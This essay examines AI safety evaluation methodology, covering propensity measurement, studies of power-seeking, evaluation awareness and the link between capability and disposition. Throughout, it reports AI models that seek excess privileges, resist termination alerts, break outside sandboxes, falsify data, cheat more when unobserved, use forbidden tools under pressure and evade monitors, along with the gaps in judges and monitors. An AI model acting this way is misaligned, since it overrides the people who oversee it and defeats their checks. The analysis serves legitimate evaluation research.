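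To limit circular analysis, the testers tried each adjustment to a setting on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. If they had adjusted only the version with a threat until some model misbehaved, the version without one would have looked safer even if the threat itself had no effect. This method protects the comparisons between features, but the settings still aren't typical, because the testers designed them to bring out bad behaviour.

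### What the effects suggest

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. Where either had a clear effect in a single model and setting, it raised the rate 92% of the time. That consistency is hard to explain by the details of a single scenario.

Järviniemi and colleagues also estimated how much of the explainable variation came from the strategic features. They fitted the regression four times and recorded how well each version predicted the data (its log-likelihood). A is the result with only the strategic features, B with only the non-strategic ones, C with all twelve and D with none:

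strategic share = [(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2(C − D)]

The letters in the formula don't refer to the three systems. The formula averages the improvement in prediction from adding the strategic features first and from adding them after the others, then divides by the improvement from all the features together. For example, suppose the strategic features alone improved the prediction by 60 points, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. The strategic features would add 60 points if added first and 100 − 50 = 50 if added last, so their share would be (60 + 50) / 200, or 55%.

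The real figure was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The figure did not clearly rise or fall with capability. There was too little evidence for a useful estimate for six of the 23 models, in some cases because they misbehaved too rarely. The exact split means little, because a different choice of twelve features would have changed it. One of the strongest strategic features, a goal stated in the prompt, is itself an instruction. A model that acts on that goal may be doing the same thing as a model that obeys an instruction to consult humans, but only the first counts as strategic.

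Efficacy, meaning whether an action would achieve its aim, is a better test of whether a model acts for the sake of an outcome, and it had only a small effect. In one version, the assistant's refusal to send an email could achieve nothing because the two people were due to meet later that day. A system aiming to stop the message should behave differently when refusing can't stop it. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They add that some models may have missed the cues about efficacy, which were often subtle, whereas a goal conflict could fill several paragraphs.

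The study also found signs that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but this finding depends heavily on a few ambiguous settings. When Järviniemi and colleagues removed four of them, including the one with the unsent email, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. Those models' strategic share also fell.

UK AISI concludes in its summary that the results support seeing earlier examples of misbehaviour as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, which seems right. They avoid calling the behaviour misaligned and write that their work gives no direct evidence on the deeper questions, because they had no explicit account of what the models believed or were trying to bring about. The results show that incentives in a setting change what models do,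 but not whether a conflict gives a model a reason to act or just draws its attention to the opportunity.

### Propensity as an ideal band

Rates from different tests are hard to compare because each depends on its own mix of situations. Educational testing has a standard solution for abilities, called item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question on one scale. Its usual formula is:

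P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. More ability always helps.

More of a propensity does not always help. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question two limits, with an ideal band between them:

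P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

θ is now the model's level of the propensity. The first σ falls towards zero when θ is well below the lower limit b_l, and the second does so when θ is well above the upper limit b_u. A is a scaling factor that makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make a larger for narrow bands, so that the chance at each limit stays near 50%. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the second σ equals 1 and the formula turns back into the one for abilities.

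In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. The propensity is risk aversion, and the band runs from −3 to 1. With a starting value of 1 for *a*, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always picks the best option. This falls to about 54% of the time at 1 and about 17% at 2, because more risk-averse models take the safe $10 more often.

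Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities:

- a preference for red or blue
- risk aversion
- introversion or extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about.

For each, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that wrong answers would reflect a propensity more than a lack of ability. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned each question its band on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then found the θ that best fitted each tested model's answers. Without any prompting, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking, while Nemo was almost neutral at −0.05.

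They also told the 12 models to adopt each level from −3 to +3. For most models and propensities, the measured level followed the instructed one closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. This is good evidence that the scale responds to what it is supposed to measure. But a measured propensity can therefore depend heavily on a sentence in the prompt, so a developer would have to state which prompt produced a score.

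Adding propensities slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, a predictor given only the abilities each question required averaged about 0.68, and adding information about ultracrepidarianism raised this by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three of the propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was excluded from the predictor's training data, with gains for 10 of 12 models. There was no reliable gain when the training data included questions from the same benchmarks. These predictors used the ratings of the questions, not the fitted θ, so the gains are more direct evidence for the rating scheme than for the measured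 propensities.

### Could the band measure power-seeking?

A band suits power-seeking because a system that never asks for access will fail at many legitimate jobs, while one that takes everything it can will overstep. For each task, the lower limit could be the least acquisitive a system can be and still get what the job needs, and the upper limit the most acquisitive it can be and still stay within what the job permits. An archive job that allows the system to request a larger budget would have a wider band than one that forbids such requests.

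The scores then depend on how the tester defines success. If success means a finished archive, taking the payroll machines never counts against a system, so the upper limit disappears and the formula becomes the one for abilities. B and C would outscore A. The tester therefore has to count a finished archive as a failure if the system broke a rule to finish it, and whoever sets the bands has to know what the hospital permits, which the task text may not include.

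A more serious problem is that the formula gives each system a single θ. C may stay within its limits on nine tasks and far exceed them on the tenth, where the gain is large and nobody is checking. Its fitted θ would fall between these extremes, perhaps matching that of a system that oversteps slightly on every task. A tester might notice that one value fits C's record badly, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that two numbers per system might work better. Even a good fit would not distinguish B from C if both overstep equally often for different reasons. The researchers have used the method only on short-answer questions and leave long tasks with tools to future work.

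The method could measure a general tendency to overreach on a common scale, once someone has rated enough agent tasks. Identifying the purpose of the overreach requires comparing situations in which B and C should behave differently.

### A test to separate B from C

B takes access only when its current task needs it, while C also takes access that will be useful later. A test can distinguish them by varying how much the task needs the access and how long the access lasts.

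- The disposition is a tendency to acquire or keep access that no assigned task explains.
- Each run has two assignments. The first is the hospital archive, with a statement that no more archive work will follow. The second is an unrelated job, such as checking a website for broken links, which the system can easily finish with its permitted tools. A notes file carries over from one to the other.
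- The opportunity is the payroll password in the log file, on a simulated network. A separate ability test confirms that the system can find and use it.
- The act that counts is saving the password for later, or using it in the second assignment. The tester records any use in the first assignment separately.
- The prompt gives no goal beyond the two assignments and contains no threat to the system. The only pressure is a computing budget that runs out in half of the runs.
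- The files and messages come from real archive work, and the developer keeps the whole scenario out of training.
- For the control, the log states in half of the runs that the password expires that night, and in the other half that it is valid for a year.

Crossing the two variations gives four versions. If C has a use for payroll access and doesn't expect to be caught, the three systems should behave as follows.

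| Budget | Password | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out | Valid for a year | Reports and waits | Uses it, doesn't keep it | Uses it and keeps it |
| Runs out | Expires that night | Reports and waits | Uses it, doesn't keep it | Uses it, doesn't keep it |
| Is sufficient | Valid for a year | Leaves it | Leaves it | Keeps it |
| Is sufficient | Expires that night | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

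The tester should measure how much more often a system keeps the lasting password than the expiring one. B should show no difference, and neither should a careless system that copies everything into its notes, even though it would keep passwords often. C should show a clear difference even when the budget is sufficient. Nobody knows C's goals in advance, so the tester should repeat the test with other resources, such as spare computing time or a copy of the patient records.

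If no system keeps the password in the first trials, the tester may make the password easier to notice, but should try each change on all four versions at once. If the tester adjusted only the version with a sufficient budget and a lasting password until some system kept the password, the adjustments themselves would produce the expected difference between versions.

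## How much a measured rate proves

A low rate in a propensity evaluation may not be a fact about the model. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured how often AI agents seek power while doing ordinary computer maintenance and found a rate of 1.82%. They published enough of their counts for others to redo the arithmetic.

### A worked case

Each model acted as the administrator of a Linux computer inside a sandbox and did ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Every task could be completed legitimately but also gave the model an opportunity to take more than the task needed. For example, a model that had to create an auditor's account with read-only access to the logs could also give itself permanent administrator rights. The models wrote their reasoning beside each command and saw the results of automated checks as they worked.

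The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Each attempted the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 attempts in 280 conversations. The conditions varied whether the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the checks, and whether it included a notice that people would review the model's work for shortcuts.

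| Termination threat | Notice of review | Tasks flagged as power-seeking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14 of 700 | 2.00% |
| Yes | No | 7 of 700 | 1.00% |
| No | Yes | 15 of 700 | 2.14% |
| Yes | Yes | 15 of 700 | 2.14% |

If the models were trying to preserve themselves, the threat should have raised the rate. The threat alone gave the lowest rate, but the difference between 7 and 14 cases could easily be due to chance.

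Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the transcripts. To check that it could recognise power-seeking at all, the researchers ran a positive control in which they explicitly told a model to acquire extra privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect power-seeking this open, but one extra line in a configuration file is much harder to spot. The model in the control was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the judge was grading output from the same model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry about Anthropic's tests, where agreement between models of one family may reflect shared assumptions.

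### Checking the judge

Two people with backgrounds in AI safety and software engineering read all 51 flagged tasks and 51 that the judge had passed as harmless. They confirmed 40 of the flagged tasks as power-seeking and rejected 11. They found no missed cases among the 51 harmless tasks or the additional ones they read.

The simplest correction is to keep the confirmed share, 40/51 of 1.82%, which gives about 1.43%. Azarm and colleagues use a general formula for imperfect judges:

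θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

θ is the corrected rate and p is the rate the judge reported. q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that the judge passed as harmless, and q₁ is the share of real cases that it caught. With 2,749 harmless tasks passed and 11 wrongly flagged, q₀ is 2,749/2,760, or 0.996. With no missed cases, q₁ is 1. The result is (0.0182 + 0.996 − 1) / 0.996, which is again about 1.43%. The two methods have to agree, because if the judge missed nothing, the real cases are simply the 40 confirmed ones.

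People read only a sample of the 2,749 harmless tasks. The paper's table lists them all as confirmed by people, and the researchers explain that they extended the agreement in their sample to the rest. Some scaling up is necessary because half of the original 102-task sample was flagged, compared with under 2% of all tasks. Using that sample alone would make q₀ 51/62 and the corrected rate negative. The scaled-up figure is a reasonable best estimate, but it treats a small sample check as a check of every task.

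The correction also applies the same q₀ to every model, although the judge may have made more mistakes about some models than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a corrected rate of 5.56%, while the other six averaged about 0.7%, so it accounts for more than half of all the power-seeking in the study. Much of its power-seeking consisted of finishing a task, seeing the name of the next one in the queue, guessing what that involved and starting it. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this behavior to hallucination.

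The rate also depends on which behavior the researchers chose not to count. Partway through some runs, they sent the model a security alert with a verification code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The paper's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but the researchers scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. There is a case for scoring them separately, because Claude took the alerts for attempts to trick it. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, since the researchers couldn't send a system message mid-conversation. But counting the refusals as power-seeking would have made the reported rate much higher.

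A measured rate of zero can also be misleading. Grok 4 Fast had no flagged tasks, but it usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never completed more than 43% in any condition. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Grok's rate may be zero more because it gave up early than because it was staying within limits.

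### What no cases in 1,000 runs allows

Suppose a tester watches 1,000 independent runs and sees no misconduct. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a tester sees no cases of a behavior in 1,000 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A rate of up to 0.3% would mean up to 3,000 cases in a million similar opportunities, and a popular model could have a million opportunities very quickly. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs with no cases.

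The same arithmetic applies to the human check in *SysAdmin*. The readers found no missed cases among 51 harmless tasks, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7%. At that rate, there would be about 157 missed cases among 2,749 tasks, and the true rate of power-seeking would be 7% instead of 1.4%. The readers checked more than 51 tasks, which lowers the limit, but the paper does not give the final number. If they read 500 in all, at most about 16 cases would be missing.

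These limits assume that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Grok 4 Fast's 400 clean tasks would put its rate below 0.75% if each were a separate trial. But they came from 40 conversations of ten tasks each, and a model that starts a conversation cautiously may well stay cautious throughout. If only the conversations count as separate trials, up to 7.2% of them could involve power-seeking. Every conversation also had the same ten tasks in the same order, so more runs would improve the estimate for those tasks but would not show how the model behaves on others.

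For a measured rate to predict a model's later behavior, its later opportunities to misbehave also have to resemble the tested ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model works on very hard hacking challenges and could cheat by breaking into a service outside its target. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. But UK AISI put Astra in other simulated hacking challenges, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI later added a warning that the zero in its own test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. In a post reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI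 обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models need to behave well in far more situations than it could ever test.

This matters most for a system like C, which might pass up a thousand ordinary chances and then take the first one worth the risk.

Replaying real work can make the tested situations more representative. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had the new model write that turn while another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 of Sol's. It flagged neither model in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the turns were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the absence of flags would put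 the rate of such actions below about 55 in a million. This is a far stronger result than 1,000 invented scenes could give, but it covers only coding at OpenAI, one turn at a time.

### When the model notices the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a measured rate either too low or too high. The sitter may leave the car keys alone if she spots a hidden camera, but she may not phone a plumber if she thinks the burst pipe is a drill.

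Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, as Azarm and colleagues did for all their transcripts. Such remarks have become common in newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in up to half of its samples from Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared a safety test with similar situations in real use.

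In its automated audits, Anthropic instead has an investigator review each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means that the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made.

| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Share |
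|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed coding tasks | Test awareness in written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | Test awareness in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests | Test awareness in written reasoning | 41.1% to 50.6%, depending on effort |
| Six models in Hsu and Arnesen's safety test | Test awareness in written reasoning | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models in real use | Test awareness in written reasoning | 4.6% to 23.5% |
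| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's audits | Internal signs connected to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal signs connected to a choice | 43% |

These percentages measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it, and that neither the representation nor the mention reliably predicts how much its behaviour will change. Anthropic likewise warns in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell the two apart without saying so. A model that mentions being tested less often may therefore still recognise tests as often as before.

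### Saying so and acting on it

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how a run will be graded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for both in the model's written reasoning, but concedes that this monitoring cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

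Changing what a model believes about its situation is the direct way to test whether that belief affects its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models cheat and added one line at the top saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that a rate measured in an obvious test could be far too low for Fable 5.2.

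Researchers can also suppress the model's internal signal of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Awareness of the test may have been keeping the behaviour down, but the rise alone doesn't prove it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains that the adjustment may overlap with the internal pattern that makes the model refuse harmful requests. If so, it would weaken refusals directly, whatever the model believed about the test.

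Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models respected warnings, such as a message denying access. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the less expected direction. Their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Infobae reports the researchers' caveats that they could match the test to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

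Adding a safety margin to a measured rate won't fix its error, because the error can go either way. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2's awareness shaped a choice, but not whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader doesn't know which way to adjust the rate.

Comparing only runs in which models don't mention testing partly controls for their awareness of being tested. When OpenAI kept only the replayed tasks in which neither model mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the difference isn't only due to awareness the models state, though they may also recognize a test without saying so. Replaying real work also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports rates of awareness close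 to those in real use. Astra still mentioned testing in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from a mix of models.

A precisely measured rate can still be weak evidence about a model's alignment. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The 0.17% estimate is statistically precise, but Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time. Anthropic had gone further in October 2025, withholding the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (Willison, 2025).

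### The case that tests exaggerate

Critics of this research have mostly worried that the measured rates are too high. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many scientists thought she was composing phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

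Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at UK AISI, find the same faults in studies of scheming: anecdotes in place of rates, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes human motives to models. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hires a worker online and lies to him to get past a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves.

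The critics' sharpest point is that the cover story affects how people interpret a model's behavior. A model ordered both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers report that it resists shutdown. If a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, the conflict has the same form, but nobody will call the model a threat to humanity for wavering. The critics also compare models to actors, since playing a gangster on stage is poor evidence of how someone behaves at home.

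Some later results support Summerfield and colleagues. Hsu and Arnesen's test made models look worse than they were in use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more eager to please became better at noticing tests. Strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy also raised one model's test awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming did. Some misbehaviour in tests may therefore come from models giving researchers what they seem to want. *SysAdmin* has rates and control conditions, but describing Gemini's early start on the next job as power-seeking is the kind of loose description that Summerfield and colleagues object to.

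Defenders of the research reply that one example proves a dangerous behaviour is possible, and that waiting for perfect experiments could mean waiting too long. Summerfield and colleagues grant that models improve so fast that running every control could make a study useless by the time it appears. But they argue that a single case can't show whether a behaviour is a tendency or an accident, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats.

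Real incidents have since made the defenders' case stronger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real company, so such behaviour is not limited to contrived stories. OpenAI also reports that it built tests from failures of a long-running model inside the company, and that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. If so, an artificial scene can measure something that matters outside it. Even with this evidence, blackmail in 96% of runs of one scene does not show how often a model would blackmail anyone at work. Estimating that requires counts from real use.

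## Whether autonomy thresholds track goal-directedness or power-seeking

Autonomy thresholds concern what systems can do and how fast research moves, but crossing one could be evidence about a system's goals if more capable systems also tend to be more goal-directed. Researchers disagree about whether long tasks require goals. Two studies have each measured both ability and disposition in a single set of models.

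### Why long tasks might require goals

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2023 that being good at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same. In his post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he responded to people who said language models had turned out not to want very much. He argued that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects, and that this was no coincidence.

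He uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

The argument has three steps:

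1. A long task runs into surprises that nobody could have listed in advance.
2. To finish it anyway, a system has to notice that it is off course, find another route and return to the same target.
3. A system that keeps returning to a target despite obstacles wants that target, in Soares's sense.

Soares calls his point vague and almost tautological, and the third step is indeed true by definition. The second step is an empirical claim with some evidence for it. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and tests this with small artificial problems. Models' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary and concerns how well models adapt when given a task.

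Power-seeking requires a further step. A system that can replan will sometimes find that more money or access would get it past an obstacle, and if it ignores limits, it will behave like B. Soares thinks a system good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions is unlikely to be the main one. That would make it more like C, but the three steps don't support that conclusion, because they apply equally well to a target that somebody assigned.

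Critics of the post made a similar objection. Suppose a person asks a language model how to achieve X, a program carries out the suggestion, and the program asks the model again whenever something goes wrong. The combined system keeps returning to X, so it wants X in Soares's sense. But the person could replace X with Y tomorrow, and the system wouldn't resist. Most arguments about AI risk concern a different kind of wanting.

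### Why competence might not need aims of its own

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, finishes the document and stops. Some services could be agents, but Drexler does not consider agents "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*).

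Services could do AI research too. One might propose experiments, another write the code and a third check the results, while people decide what to study next. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued for a related idea, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own.

Drexler's argument assumes that whatever connects the services does not itself behave like an agent. This is plausible if people connect them. But if a program asks for a new plan after each failed experiment and continues until the research is finished, the program and its services together adapt towards a goal, even if every service stops after an hour. The argument also depends on companies building AI this way. At present they often give one general model a long task and let it run, so an argument about what is possible may not describe the systems they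 are testing.

Soares's side must assume that the system itself, rather than the people or software around it, keeps track of the target. To conclude that the system seeks power, they must also assume that it puts the target above the limits people set, as in B, or keeps the target after the task ends, as in C. System A is meant as a counterexample because it replans as well as the others but only within its limits. An invented system can't prove that real ones like it exist, so the question has to be tested experimentally.

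### Ability and disposition in twelve models

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous abilities, whether or not they have them yet. Each scenario gives a model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the other relies on a dangerous ability in hacking, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which includes the model copying itself and acquiring resources. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do.

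The safe tool then returns an error every time, and the model learns that it did not cause the error. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

A run starts at level 0, with no pressure. The model then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last, and the senders progress from automated systems to executives and board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model, prospects of more influence, or assurances that hardly anyone is checking. The model has up to 12 turns at each level, and the run ends if it uses the forbidden tool. Combining each of the 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

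The table gives the share of runs in which a model used the forbidden tool, for seven of the 12 models.

| Model | No pressure | By the highest pressure | Self-proliferation only, by the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 70.7% |
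| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 52.8% |

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of stronger pressure, because the higher figure counts a lapse at any level. A model with a constant 5% chance of lapsing at each of the 13 levels would reach 49% by the end, even if the messages made no difference. In the average model, 58% of lapses happened before the second message, and only 11% came in the last six messages combined.

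When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time. But wording had a large effect on what they did. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate of using it from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about its consequences stayed the same.

Sehwag and colleagues compared these rates with ability, using the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The correlation was about 0.10, which they take as a sign that capability and propensity are largely separate. They describe more capable models as misbehaving slightly more often in a chart caption, but as slightly safer in the text. The data can't settle the direction, since a correlation of 0.10 in 12 models is compatible with anything from about −0.50 to 0.64. LMArena ratings are also a poor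 measure of the ability to work alone for days, so the study doesn't test whether autonomy is correlated with misbehaviour.

It also doesn't test for an aim like C's. Sehwag and colleagues assume that the model's main motive is to finish its task, and models most often explained their use of the forbidden tool by citing the task's importance. The prospect of more influence was the least effective kind of pressure, with an average rate of 42.8%, compared with 49.0% for financial losses. It should have been the most effective if the models had been after power. A model that chose a self-proliferation tool was probably breaking a rule to get its job done, as B would, rather than trying to spread.

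GPT-4o gave up at 52.1% of the pressure levels, more than any other model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up at 5.2%. Yet GPT-4o still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of runs, so giving up at one level did not mean it would give up at the next.

### Thirteen models and five motives

Huang and colleagues measured autonomy more directly. Their score averages results on two sets of tasks. One covers steps of self-replication, such as finding a model's weights and copying them to another computer, and the other is SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of real software problems. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five Qwen models from Alibaba.

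For disposition, they scored five "misaligned motives" from 0 to 1:

- **Curiosity** is exploring beyond the task. A model scores higher if it asks a question when a request is ambiguous, or if it accepts a risk in order to explore.
- **Self-preservation** covers refusing missions that would endanger the model and changing a settled answer when that answer would threaten its survival.
- **Power-seeking** covers choosing power in multiple-choice questions where there is no task to finish, and adding resources or authority to plans for a task.
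- **Pro-AI bias** is favouring AI systems over equally competent people, or text by AI over text by people.
- **Sycophancy** is giving in to a user who is wrong, or endorsing harmful conduct.

Some of these are odd signs of misalignment. A model that asks what an unclear request means would often be doing what its user wants, and A might get a worse curiosity score than B for checking before it acts. The two halves of the power-seeking score are more useful, because choosing power when there is no task resembles C, while adding resources to a plan resembles B. But averaging the halves hides that difference. In both halves, models also only answer questions or write plans, so a model could score high without ever acquiring power or resources.

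Pro-AI bias and sycophancy were the strongest motives, with many models scoring around 0.5 or more. Power-seeking and self-preservation were usually lower and varied widely between models.

The main evidence that ability and motives rise together comes from three Qwen models that can work with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Thinking raised their average motive score by 18% to 33%, including from 0.29 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It also generally improved their capabilities, especially autonomy. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies misaligned motives.

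This comparison has the strength that only the mode differs within each model, but it covers just three models from one family. If thinking were equally likely to raise or lower a model's score, all three scores would rise one time in eight. The average also mixes five motives. Thinking increased pro-AI bias the most, and a model that becomes more likely to prefer an AI doctor to an equally good human one has not become more power-seeking.

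Other results from the study are evidence against a close link. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but in 400 simulated cases GPT-5.2 was much less likely to carry out a specified harmful act without a monitor noticing. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily the models evade monitoring. Across the models, the average score was 0.71 for recognising that a monitor was present but only 0.21 for sabotaging one.

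Huang and colleagues also changed a model's disposition while leaving most of its ability intact. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples for each of the three motives on which it scored above 0.3 (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 85.7. A threshold based on ability would treat the two versions alike. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, so they don't establish that the model's autonomy stayed the same. Power-seeking was left out because the model scored below 0.3 on it. When they trained another version on all five motives, its failure rate also fell to 25%, but its benchmark average dropped to 83.5.

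The study's headline correlation of 0.84 is between failure rates in the 400 cases and the overall loss-of-control score, which combines motive with capability and monitoring evasion. It does not show a link between capability and motives. Some correlation is expected because Huang and colleagues built each case around one measured aspect of each factor. The cases also supply some of the motive. In one, the model's standing instructions include hiding a copy of malware before deleting the original, so a model that does this is partly following instructions.

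### Agreement and conflict

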